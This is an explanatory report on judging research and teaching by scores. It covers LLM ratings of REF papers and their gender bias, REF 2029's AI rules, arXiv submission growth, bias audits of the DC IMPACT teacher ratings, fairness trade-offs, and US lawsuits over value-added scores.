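| Papers averaged | Typical error | Chance of putting averages of 3.0 and 3.3 in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (one person) | 0.61 stars | 36% |
| 200 (a department) | 0.09 stars | Under 1% |

So the same model could rank two departments almost perfectly and still choose the weaker of two candidates for promotion more than a third of the time. Results for departments are better. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's scores for departments' descriptions of their research environments with the panels' scores. Correlations were typically between 0.65 and 0.80, though classics showed no significant relation and clinical medicine only a weak one. These descriptions normally identify the university, so ChatGPT may partly have been scoring the university's reputation.

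The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. If ChatGPT undervalues a method, it undervalues every paper by an academic who uses that method, and averaging across her papers won't correct the error. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found higher scores for theory, statistics, experiments and algorithms, and lower scores for surveys and convenience samples. Scores also varied with field, country, text length and writing style. Some of these differences may be real differences in quality, but an academic whose research relies on interviews with nurses has reason to worry that the model will undervalue her work.

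### Does ChatGPT favour men's papers?

Kousha and Thelwall tested for a gender difference in ChatGPT's scores for 89,744 articles from the 2021 REF. They did not give ChatGPT the authors' names. Within each subject area, they ranked the articles once by ChatGPT's score and once by the department's REF average, and checked whose papers ranked higher by ChatGPT's score than by the REF average. Papers with a male first author gained more in 23 of the 34 areas. The difference was statistically significant in 13 areas, and 11 of those favoured men. Most of the differences were small.

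A model that isn't given authors' names can still be influenced by topics and methods that are more common among men. Kousha and Thelwall checked one other explanation for the gender gap, the complexity of the abstracts, but it did not account for the difference. Among single-author papers, there was no gap in the social sciences, arts and humanities.

The departmental averages could also have produced some of the gap. Every article in a department gets the same REF figure, so if the panels rated men's papers slightly higher than women's within the same departments, a model that agreed exactly with the panels would seem to favour men. This concern is well founded because an earlier citation study that used the true grades of individual articles found a small advantage for women, whereas the departmental averages show an advantage for men. The ChatGPT study is a good reason for caution, but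 it doesn't establish that ChatGPT is more biased than the experts.

When a model is given authors' names, the effect depends on the model. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment in which Vasu and colleagues changed only the author details on 252 machine-learning papers. Gemini and Llama tended to favor male names, while ChatGPT-4o mini and Mistral tended to favor female ones, though the effects were small. In another experiment, with 330 economics papers, several models gave higher ratings when the supposed author was a famous male economist than when it was a famous woman or when no author was named. Hiding the names is an easy fix, but a promotion committee usually wants to judge a named person's whole record.

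Much of this research used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. Current models are far stronger and may well judge a full article better, but they can still reproduce the preferences of the experts they imitate.

### The rules for REF 2029

The final guidance for REF 2029, the UK's next national research assessment, was published on 11 November 2026. It bars panel members from uploading submitted material to an AI tool and from using AI to generate judgements of quality (Salmon, 2026, *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*). AI may help only with internal administration (Roberts, 2026, *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*). Citation data remain available to the medical and science panels, though these two use them differently from each other, and to one sub-panel in the social sciences. The arts and humanities panels won't use them. This roughly matches how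 strongly citations are linked to quality in each field.

Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that Catriona Firth of Research England, which helps run the REF, said the exercise was "not the place to experiment" because so much money was at stake. Firth said that any radical change after 2029 must first pass tests and that academics and policymakers must believe it is robust. The second condition may be harder to meet. Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment* describes "widespread scepticism" in a Bristol-led study, although some universities were already using generative AI to assess research quality.

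The ban is weakest at those universities. Panels grade only what universities choose to submit, and long before that a university may grade its own staff's papers to decide which ones to send. The University of Liverpool lets AI help with modelling and editing but reserves every decision on quality and selection for people, according to its *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation*. Elsewhere, a lecturer whose papers fail an internal AI screening could have a weaker case for promotion, even though no REF panel would have been allowed to judge her that way. Richard Watermeyer, who led the Bristol study, and the research-policy scholar James Wilsdon doubt that the national ban will be easy to sustain.

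### What AI does to publication counts

Publication counts used to give some indication of effort, since a paper took months to write, but that link is weakening. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before or alongside journal publication. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions in arXiv's artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the last two of those years.

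Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make some research tasks faster and easier, so many of the extra papers may be good. But moderators also see more thin papers and more "salami" papers, which split one study into several publications. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Because the limit applies only to the person who submits, large collaborations can get around it by taking turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

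Thresholds are the most vulnerable, because they move with everyone else's output. Suppose the median professor in a field has published 10 articles in five years and a candidate has published 12. If all her colleagues use AI to publish 50% more articles, the median rises to 15. She is now below it, although her research is no worse. She can respond by reading less and publishing more, or by splitting her next study into three papers.

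Citations inflate as well, since every extra paper brings its own list of references. Normalising by field and year corrects for the general inflation, but not for an author who generates ten thin papers and cites herself in each. arXiv has said it will ban authors for a year if it finds incontrovertible evidence, such as invented references, that they didn't check what a language model wrote for them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports doubts that anyone can police this at scale. Even if enforced, the ban would not stop authors from inflating their publication counts with correct but trivial papers.

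### The reformers and their critics

Scientists organised against this kind of counting long before language models could write papers. In the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, drafted in 2012, editors and publishers asked universities not to judge individual papers or people by journal-based measures such as the impact factor. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive.) Hundreds of universities and funders have gone further by signing the European Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment (2022), which commits them to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement by peers and abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

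The case against the impact factor is very strong. Vincent Larivière and colleagues (2016) published the distribution of citations for eleven journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Between 65 and 75 percent of the articles had fewer citations than their journal's impact factor, because a few highly cited papers raise the average. Judging a paper by its journal therefore gives most authors credit for citations to other people's work. Italy's rise in self-citation also supports the reformers. They have less evidence for their remedy, which is to have committees read the work, since committees that read carefully can still be unfair.

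Academic promotions in Spain showed how unfair human evaluators can be. For several years, Spain assigned evaluators to national promotion committees by lottery, which let Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues (2015) compare candidates who drew an evaluator they had close ties with to similar candidates who did not. A candidate's chance of promotion was about 50 percent higher if the committee included someone such as her doctoral supervisor, a co-author or a colleague. Some of these evaluators may have known of real strengths that others couldn't see, but the later publications of the people they promoted suggest that favouritism also played a part.

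Critics of the reform say that indicators restrain this. Their best evidence comes from the first large citation database, the Science Citation Index, which appeared in 1963. For technical reasons it covered only some journals and years, so some of a scientist's citations became easy to look up while others stayed practically invisible. Sebastian Hager, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2024) found that visible citations predicted moves to better departments more strongly than invisible ones did. Highly cited scientists in obscure departments and members of minorities gained most, because hiring committees that had never heard of them could now see that other scientists valued their work.

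But those scientists had earned their citations before anyone was counting them. Italian professors knew the formula, and candidates today know it too and have software that can write the papers. Citation data are therefore more useful for finding people whom a committee would otherwise overlook than for setting a minimum that everyone must meet. A minimum rewards a candidate for adding two well-placed references to her own work. The European agreement permits using citation data to find overlooked people, because it allows indicators to support peer judgement.

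## How can a scoring system be audited for unfairness?

An auditor should first establish what the score ought to measure, recompute a sample of scores from the raw data and estimate their reliability. She should then compare scores across groups of teachers, count how many from each group fall into each rating category and follow what happens to those teachers afterwards. A single fairness measure cannot replace these steps, because a biased score can pass one common test and fail another.

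The District of Columbia's public schools illustrate most of the steps. In 2009 they introduced IMPACT, a composite rating of teachers that the district uses to decide on dismissals and bonuses. Since then a contractor has found a mistake in the scores, a national committee has reviewed the system, and the district has published its own analysis of ratings by race.

### What the score should measure

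Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, the thing someone wants to measure, from its operational definition, the procedure that produces the number. For example, good teaching is a construct, and one operational definition of it is the average amount by which a teacher's pupils exceed their predicted test results. An auditor should write down both, along with the decision the score will inform, because unfairness often comes from a mismatch between the construct and its operational definition.

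A clear example comes from American health care. Some providers wanted to offer extra care to the patients who needed it most, but their models predicted which patients would cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with similar needs. Only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed this, because the model could have predicted costs perfectly and still selected the wrong patients.

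IMPACT had problems at this first step. *Improving Teacher Quality* (2015), a review by a National Research Council committee, found that the district had not collected evidence that its value-added scores were valid for judging teachers, and that most states using such scores had not done so either. The committee also could not determine how the district converted most teachers' percentile ranks into scores on a four-point scale, and without that rule an auditor can't check whether the district applied it correctly.

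### The calculation error of 2013

In December 2013 the D.C. school district disclosed that its contractor, Mathematica, had miscalculated value-added scores for the previous school year. Ujifusa (2013) reported in *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers* that the error lowered the ratings of 22 teachers and raised those of 22 others. The district called the impact small because it employed about 4,000 teachers, but only about 440 of them had value-added scores, so the error affected about one in ten of those.

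One of the 44 teachers had lost her job. The district had rated her "ineffective", which allows immediate dismissal, when the correct rating was "minimally effective", which allows it only after two years in a row at that rating. The district offered her the job back with back pay. Three others had missed bonuses of $15,000 each.

The district's head of personnel, Jason Kamras, blamed a "programming error" by the contractor, according to Education Week (2013). HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* reprints his letter to the teachers' union, in which he credits Mathematica with finding the mistake and discloses a second problem. The district had weighted administrators' observations at 60 percent and visiting experts' at 40 percent without clearly telling teachers. Several employees and the district's lawyers had pointed this out, and the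 district recalculated the affected ratings with a simple average.

Both corrections only raised scores. Teachers whose value-added scores should have fallen kept their original scores, and the district decided not to tell them. This was considerate towards people who had done nothing wrong, but it left known errors in the records.

Since equal numbers of ratings were too high and too low, a check of the district's average could easily have missed the problem. Recomputing individual scores would probably have found it. If a tenth of scores are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one wrong score. If only 1 percent are wrong, an auditor in a large district needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance of finding one. The auditor also has to write a separate program, because rerunning the contractor's would repeat its mistake. Houston's school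 district did not verify any of its scores.

Outsiders can't audit a scoring system without its technical documents. In 2010 a critic in The Hechinger Report questioned some of the dismissals by the District of Columbia Public Schools (DCPS) and complained that the district had not disclosed how it calculated the scores. Education Next's *Professor Pallas's Inept, Irresponsible Attack on DCPS* replied that he had mistaken a layman's guide for the actual method. If the reply is right, his mistake strengthens his complaint about disclosure.

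### Reliability in each group

Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whose value-added score rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in one year. A few jumps this large will occur with any noisy score, though Jacobs and Wallach take Clifford's as a sign of unreliability. If the figures are percentiles and consecutive scores correlate at 0.35, about one in 140 teachers at the 6th percentile will reach the 96th or higher the next year.

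An auditor therefore needs the correlation for all teachers and for each group separately. If one group has noisier scores because its classes are smaller, a single figure for the whole district will not show this.

### Raw gaps and adjusted gaps

DCPS's analysis of its ratings, *IMPACT Data Trends*, reports that white teachers' overall IMPACT scores in 2018–19 were 0.42 standard deviations higher than Black teachers'. It also gives averages for each component, which show where the gap was largest.

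| Component | White teachers' lead over Black teachers, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the school community, rated by administrators | 0.51 |
| Classroom observation | 0.43 |
| Pupil achievement on assessments chosen with the school | 0.20 |
| Value-added score | 0.12 |
| Pupil survey | −0.02 |

A raw gap like this does not prove bias. The groups may differ in experience or in how well they teach, and the two components with the smallest gaps are the two that take account of a teacher's pupils. But the table gives an auditor a reason to look first at the rating of commitment to the school, which has the widest gap and for which the National Research Council had earlier found no sign of quality control.

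When the district then compared teachers in the same school and adjusted for sex, age group and type of post, the gap in observation ratings fell from 0.16 to 0.07 points on the four-point scale. The remaining gap isn't proof of bias either, because the district did not adjust for any separate evidence of teaching quality.

The part of the gap that disappeared when teachers were compared only within schools could also contain bias. Teachers who moved from a high-poverty school to a richer one gained 0.20 points on average, which suggests that the same teaching earns a lower rating in a poor school. However, few teachers moved, and those who went the other way lost only 0.07 points. Black teachers made up 61 percent of staff in the high-poverty schools and 30 percent elsewhere. Comparing teachers within schools removes this disadvantage from the estimated gap, but not from Black teachers'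 ratings.

An earlier version of the district's audit wrongly reported that white observers rated white teachers 0.04 points above Black teachers. That figure compared white teachers rated by white observers with Black teachers rated by Black observers. White observers also rated Black teachers 0.04 points lower than Black observers did, so the gap in white observers' ratings was 0.08 points, the same as in Black observers' ratings.

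### Swapping names to test a language model

An auditor can test a language-model rater for bias by swapping the names and pronouns in real documents and looking for consistent differences between the model's scores for each version. Researchers tested students in much the same way by switching their tutors' names.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) audited language models using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often got at least a 4. There was almost no difference in how often the groups got at least a 3. The result depended on the cut-off, and the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the model favoured any group.

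They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and gave them to eight models. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though the gaps were smaller for models from the French company Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines or moved the job to a mostly white district.

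A later version of the study covered 11 models and found the same pattern, though the differences were often only a few percentage points, according to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. It suggests that developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models not to discriminate. Other studies have found bias in the opposite direction, and these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differ only in name, which should be enough to detect an average gap of less than 0.05 standard deviations.

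A model can pass a name-swapping test and still be unfair, because names are only one clue to who someone is. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, the differences between groups' ratings hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. If dialect explains why early ChatGPT models rated Black teachers' lessons more harshly in Hardy's study, those models could have passed the test.

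Auditors can also compare the model's scores with those of human raters. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, did this with answers from aspiring school principals in Tennessee. They found that averaging the model's scores over about ten runs gave a stable result. For the written answers, people had to mark 8 to 30 percent of the sample to estimate their agreement with the model to within 5 percent.

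Rubin and Grissom tested whether the difference between model and human scores depended on race or sex, and found mostly small and statistically insignificant effects. But only about 18 of the roughly 140 written answers in the test came from people who were not white, so the test could easily have missed a bias of 0.2 standard deviations. It also can't rule out a bias that the model shares with the human raters, as they acknowledge.

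### How a biased score can pass the four-fifths rule

Suppose 800 teachers in group A and 200 in group B perform equally well, but a biased measure lowers every B teacher's score by 0.2 standard deviations. The district flags teachers who score below a cut-off, and 10 percent of A fall below it. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations below A's average but only 1.08 below B's, so 14 percent of B fall below it. The last row of the table shows a bonus for teachers whose scores would place them in the top 10 percent of A.

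| | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as weak | 80 (10%) | 28 (14%) | 1.40 |
| Not flagged | 720 (90%) | 172 (86%) | 0.96 |
| Given a bonus | 80 (10%) | 14 (7%) | 0.69 |

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is 80 percent or less of another's. If success means not being flagged, this district passes with a ratio of 0.96, and it would keep passing until it flagged 28 percent of B, nearly three times A's rate. But the same bias fails the rule when the district awards bonuses. The rule is a poor test of dismissals because most people in every group keep their jobs.

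The 0.2 and the 1.4 are more informative than the 0.96, which shows only that most teachers in both groups were not flagged. The 0.2 is the size of the bias in the score, which an auditor can compare across measures. The 1.4 means that B teachers are flagged 1.4 times as often as teachers in the other group. Without the bias, the cut-off would have caught 20 B teachers instead of 28, so eight teachers are under suspicion because of the bias.

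An auditor also has to check whether chance could explain the gap. Without bias, a difference in flagging rates this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, but a 0.2 difference in averages would occur only about one time in ninety. Comparing averages is therefore better for detecting a bias that lowers every score in a group equally, while counting the people in each category shows how many the bias harms.

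But comparing averages can miss a problem that appears only at the cut-off. Suppose there is no bias, but A's teachers have classes of 25 and B's have classes of 10. If the district doesn't shrink the scores, and true effects and pupil-level luck vary as much as in the earlier value-added example, about 14 percent of B's teachers again fall below the cut-off, because small classes produce more extreme scores. This time B is also overrepresented among the highest scores. More data or shrinkage would address the problem, but adding 0.2 to every B teacher's score would be a mistake.

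The size of the racial gap in the District of Columbia's results also depends on which outcome is compared. In 2018–19 the district dismissed 3.5 percent of Black teachers and 1.5 percent of white teachers, so Black teachers were more than twice as likely to lose their jobs. But the ratio of the Black to the white rate of not being dismissed was 0.98. The top rating went to 37 percent of Black teachers and 54 percent of white teachers, a ratio of 0.69.

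### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Suppose now that group B has more beginners, so 20 percent of its teachers are truly weak, compared with 10 percent in group A. The district might want a flagged teacher to be equally likely to be weak in either group. It might also want good teachers in both groups to run the same risk of being flagged. The table shows a system that meets the first aim and catches 60 percent of the weak teachers in each group.

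| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teachers | 80 | 40 |
| Weak teachers flagged | 48 | 24 |
| Good teachers flagged by mistake | 32 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good teachers flagged by mistake | 4.4% | 10% |

A good teacher in B is more than twice as likely to get a false flag as one in A. If the district lowered that risk to 4.4 percent and still caught 24 weak teachers in B, about 77 percent of B's flags would be correct, compared with 60 percent of A's. A principal who knew this would have reason to take a flag more seriously for a teacher in B.

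Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general limit on scores that estimate a probability, such as the chance that a teacher is weak. If a given score corresponds to the same chance of being weak in both groups, then the average score of weak teachers, or of good ones, must differ between the groups, unless both groups have the same share of weak teachers or the prediction is perfect. The proof applies equally to human judgement.

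*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) describes how, in the 1970s, Robert Thorndike argued that comparing groups' average scores could not show whether a test was fair. Richard Darlington then proved that two leading definitions of a fair test were incompatible except in special cases.

Unequal error rates between groups are a reason to investigate a score, but they don't prove that it is biased. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) showed that a test that measures two groups without bias will generally still have different error rates for them if their true averages differ. In the group with the lower average, a larger share of the people who deserve to pass are only just above the cut-off, where a small measurement error can put them below it. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and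 Romeijn, 2022) later corrected and generalised the result.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that a score can sometimes mean the same thing in both groups while yes-or-no decisions based on it have equal error rates. Meeting both conditions requires informative data, which one year of value-added scores may not provide, and a formula that can use each person's group. Even then, flags would be correct more often in one group than in the other.

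Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such choices openly as questions of values instead of leaving them hidden in the mathematics. For dismissals, there is a strong case for giving priority to making the risk of being wrongly flagged equal among good teachers, because they could lose their jobs by mistake. If a flag leads only to coaching, it matters more that the flag means the same thing for everyone.

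### Following the consequences

Kizilcec and Lee (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* that unfairness can enter a system through the data, the model or the action people take on the results. An audit that examines only the scores will miss unfairness in those actions. It may also overlook a rule that offsets a gap in the ratings. In the District of Columbia, for example, Black teachers received the top rating less often than white teachers, but they got 55 percent of bonus payments from 2016–17 to 2018–19 while making up 54 percent of the staff. The district pays larger bonuses in high-poverty schools, where more Black teachers work.

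Blazar (2025), in *Learning from teacher evaluations that work*, traced the consequences of IMPACT ratings over ten years. In the system's first years, the district immediately dismissed nearly 4 percent of Black teachers in their first four years of teaching and threatened another 8 percent with dismissal. The figures for white teachers at the same stage were 1 and 4 percent. Among more experienced teachers, nearly 25 percent of white teachers but just over 10 percent of Black teachers received the top rating and its large financial rewards.

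From 2012–13, the district limited permanent pay rises for top-rated teachers to those in high-poverty schools. Experienced Black teachers then became slightly more likely than experienced white teachers to get one (12 percent versus 11). Among newer teachers, white teachers remained more likely than Black teachers to get one (about 12 percent versus 5). The rule did not directly help teachers with low ratings. Dismissals and threats of dismissal became less common over time, but the racial gaps in both remained.

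## Can a teacher challenge a score she cannot check?

A teacher can sometimes stop her employer from dismissing her over a score she cannot check. She will find it much harder to persuade an American court that the score is a poor measure of teaching. Houston's teachers won the right to a trial over the scores' secrecy in 2017 but lost their claim that the scores were irrational, and teachers in Florida and Tennessee lost entirely. European law offers more, including explanations and human review, but the EU's main duties for AI systems that evaluate workers won't apply until December 2027.

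### Houston's secret formula

Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal can bring a representative to a hearing, hear the evidence, cross-examine each witness against her and argue her case before the school board. In Houston in the early 2010s, these rights were of little use because the most damaging evidence could be a score that nobody at the hearing was able to recalculate.

Value-added scores were central to the district's personnel policy. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in 2012 the district made "insufficient student academic growth as reflected by value-added data" a reason for not renewing a contract. The same year it set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The district fell far short, removing only a quarter of these teachers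 even in the third year.

The union's president identified 12 members who had lost permanent contracts over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without a termination hearing. The district also approved severance packages for dozens of teachers after proposing to dismiss them or not renew their contracts, citing their performance and their pupils' lack of progress. Few of these teachers seem to have had a hearing.

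Seven teachers and the union sued in May 2014. The Texas Tribune's *Houston teachers sue* (2014) reports that they also claimed officials had pressed administrators to "manufacture deficiencies" in the lessons of teachers with low scores. The district denied telling supervisors to bring observation ratings into line with value-added scores, and the court found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question open. The question matters because an observation rating is the obvious check on a doubtful test-based score, and it cannot serve as one if the principal adjusts it to match the score.

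SAS, the company that calculated the scores, treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it to the district or the teachers. The district did not check the scores itself. It gave each teacher a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to her and her share of responsibility for their instruction. It conceded that she could not calculate her score from this information. One of its witnesses summed up the advice to teachers as "don't try to calculate your own data". Jesse Rothstein, the teachers' hired expert, had far more access to the code than any teacher, but he could not reproduce the scores either.

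The district accepted that mistakes could happen but refused to correct them one at a time. It told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's scores.

The judge's phrase for this, "house-of-cards fragility", is a little strong. Suppose one teacher's score is too low by 0.15 and the comparison group has 1,000 teachers. Correcting it raises the group's average by 0.00015, which could affect only a teacher almost exactly on a cut-off. The district could have corrected that score and left the rest alone, much as the District of Columbia did in 2013 when it raised the scores that were too low and kept the others. But the judge was right that a teacher's own records are not enough to check her score. The mistake in the District of Columbia was in the contractor's program, and no teacher could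 have found it by checking her class list.

### What the judge decided

In May 2017, Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge, ruled on Houston's request for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if no factual dispute could change the result. He considered the teachers' four claims under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, and his ruling did not end the case.

| What the teachers claimed | Result |
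|---|---|
| They had no fair chance to contest a dismissal, because they could not check their scores (procedural due process) | Could go to trial |
| The scores had no rational connection with effective teaching (substantive due process) | Dismissed |
| The system was too vague to tell teachers how to avoid a low score (substantive due process) | Dismissed |
| Matching observation ratings to scores treated teachers unequally (equal protection) | Dismissed |

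Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers for the claim that survived. The government had dismissed them for using drugs, based on urine samples that the laboratory then destroyed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the controllers had lost the chance to test the samples themselves. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one way, because experts dispute whether a value-added score can detect good teaching, while nobody seriously doubts that a laboratory can find cocaine in a sample.

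Houston replied that the constitution gave teachers no power to put SAS out of business by publishing its secrets. Smith agreed and did not ask SAS to publish anything. In his view, a public employer that can't reconcile a secret formula with a fair procedure has to give up the policy, and the company can keep its formula secret.

A footnote in the opinion limits what the teachers won. Smith called a score "accurate" if properly tested software had calculated it correctly from the right data. Access to the data and the program could therefore help a teacher whose score included another teacher's pupils, but it would not help one who is assigned the hardest-to-teach English learners every year and whose score SAS calculated correctly. Her complaint would be about validity, and the court dismissed the claim that covered it.

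The ruling was also provisional. Smith wrote that Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, but he was deciding a request by the district, and at that stage he had to read the evidence in the teachers' favour. The teachers had asked the court to ban the use of the scores in dismissals rather than award damages, so they needed to show only a realistic threat to their jobs.

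No trial followed. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that in October the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for termination. It had already dropped SAS in 2016. The teachers' union announced the settlement as the end of value-added dismissals in Houston, but the condition it describes in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* only bars the district from dismissing a teacher over a value-added score that she cannot independently test or challenge. A district with an open formula could meet that condition, and neither account mentions limits on using the scores to set pay.

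### Why weak measures survive in court

When a law doesn't affect a fundamental right or single out a protected group, such as a racial minority, American federal courts ask only whether it has a rational basis, meaning a conceivable connection with a legitimate aim. The government doesn't have to produce evidence of this connection, and the reason that justifies the law need not be the one legislators had in mind. A challenger has to rule out every conceivable reason for the law.

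Florida teachers faced this test in *Cook v. Bennett*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2015. A 2011 state law required pupils' test results to make up at least half of every teacher's evaluation, although the state's value-added model was built for teachers of English and mathematics in certain grades. Districts scored many other teachers on their pupils' English and mathematics results. They scored the rest, including those who taught the youngest and oldest pupils, on the whole school's results, which came largely from children these teachers had never taught.

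The trial judge, Mark Walker, upheld the system even though he plainly disliked it. Ravitch (2014), in *Florida judge teacher evaluation unfair but not unconstitutional*, quotes him as being "hard-pressed to find anyone" who would think it fair to the teachers of untested subjects. The appeals court also upheld it, while accepting that it had led to "some unfair results". The court reasoned that an art teacher might improve a school's atmosphere, that this might improve its mathematics results, and that paying her by those results might encourage her to help.

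The appeals court had to explain why two older cases had gone the other way. In one, from 1972, a Mississippi district had required its teachers to reach a minimum score on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to postgraduate study. Everyone in that case accepted that the exam could not predict how well a person would teach. Florida's teachers, by contrast, had conceded that a reasonable official could believe the value-added model captured "some marginal impact" of a teacher on her pupils or school. In statistical terms, a measure passes the legal test if anyone could sensibly suppose that its correlation with good teaching is above zero.

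In *Wagner et al v. Haslam et al*, Judge Aleta Trauger of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee explained the legal test for the teachers she knew would read her opinion. She wrote that a policy can be "rational" without being reasonable, sensible or effective, even if there is proof that it doesn't work. Her hypothetical examples of irrational policies were rating Tennessee's teachers by the test scores of pupils in Arizona, or by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season. She considered using school-wide scores for teachers of untested subjects crude but still rational.

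Trauger also pointed out that politicians had been correcting the policy without a court's help. Tennessee's legislature had cut the weight of school-wide growth from 35 percent to 25 percent, and then to between 10 and 15 percent. This is the best defence of judicial restraint in these cases, and it is stronger because states later scaled back their mandates, though these corrections did little for teachers who had already missed a pay rise.

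A third case, *Trout v. Knox County*, was about individual scores. Mark Taylor and Lisa Trout had strong observation ratings, but their value-added scores were too low for their district's bonuses of up to $2,000. Taylor's score covered 22 of his 142 pupils, according to Chalkbeat's *Federal judge dismisses TEA lawsuit challenging TVAAS in teacher bonuses* (2016). His four other classes were advanced, and their pupils didn't take the state's end-of-course test (Education Week, 2016). Even William Sanders, who designed the model, answered "of course not" when asked whether a score from a small fraction of a teacher's pupils was a proper basis for judging the teacher's overall effectiveness.

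Judge Harry Mattice found the criticism compelling but dismissed the case. He held that a teacher has no property right in a bonus, so the guarantee of a fair procedure did not apply, and that using a "blunt tool" does not violate the constitution.

One of Mattice's arguments is a statistical mistake. He reasoned that Tennessee's 68 percent confidence level must be acceptable because a civil trial needs only 51 percent, but the two percentages measure different things. The civil standard concerns how likely a claim is to be true, given all the evidence. A 68 percent confidence level means that the range the analysts report, one standard error either side of the score, will contain the true value in about 68 percent of cases. It doesn't mean that a teacher below the range is 68 percent likely to be weak, because that likelihood also depends on how many weak teachers there are.

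Smith reasoned the same way in Houston. He assumed that the teachers' criticisms of the model were true and still found the scores rational. Rothstein had made the district's case easier by agreeing under questioning that there is "pretty good evidence" that the scores are correlated with teachers' effects on test results. His answer matches his research, which found that most of the predicted difference between teachers is real. It also shows how low the standard for rationality is, since a score can meet it and still misplace a quarter of the people on a list.

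### Sheri Lederman's 1 out of 20

State law can be more demanding. In New York, a person can ask a court to set aside an official decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning it has no sound basis in reason or ignores the facts. The state must then defend its decision on the evidence before the judge, and a hypothetical reason is not enough.

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, a suburb of New York City, since 1997. For 2012–13 the state gave her 14 of 20 points for her pupils' growth, which counted as "effective". The next year the state gave her 1 point and rated her "ineffective". That year 61.1 percent of her pupils met the state's standard in English and 72.2 percent met it in mathematics, compared with about 31 percent across the state. Both of her percentages are consistent with a class of 18, in which one pupil changes the result by more than five percentage points.

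Lederman's pupils had not done obviously worse than the year before, when 68.75 percent met each standard. The state answered that she was confusing achievement with growth. Of the 32 pupils it counted, 26 had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. The state's expert also looked at the 100 teachers in the state whose pupils' earlier scores were most like those of Lederman's pupils. Of these teachers, 85 were rated effective or highly effective and 3 were rated ineffective.

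In Supreme Court, Albany County's *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), Justice Roger McDonough set the score aside. (In New York the Supreme Court is a trial court.) He gave five grounds:

- There was convincing evidence that such models are biased against teachers whose pupils score very high or very low.
- Lederman's class was small and had many high scorers, which affected her score disproportionately.
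- Pupils near the top of the scale could not show as much growth as others.
- Nobody had explained the fall from 14 points to 1.
- The state fixed in advance how many teachers would be in each category, however much pupils improved or declined.

McDonough found it most telling that New York fixed the share of teachers who would receive each rating. Under the state's rules, 7 percent would be highly effective, 77 percent effective, 9 percent developing and 7 percent ineffective. The state hardly tried to justify fixing these shares.

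The evidence for a ceiling on high scores is mixed. One of Lederman's pupils had a perfect percentile rank in third grade and answered 64 of 66 questions correctly in fourth grade, yet Lederman received a growth score of 27 out of 100 for that result. That score is hard to defend as a judgement on her teaching. But the state's comparison suggests that most teachers with similar pupils did fine, and McDonough set the comparison aside because it lacked detail, without showing that it was wrong.

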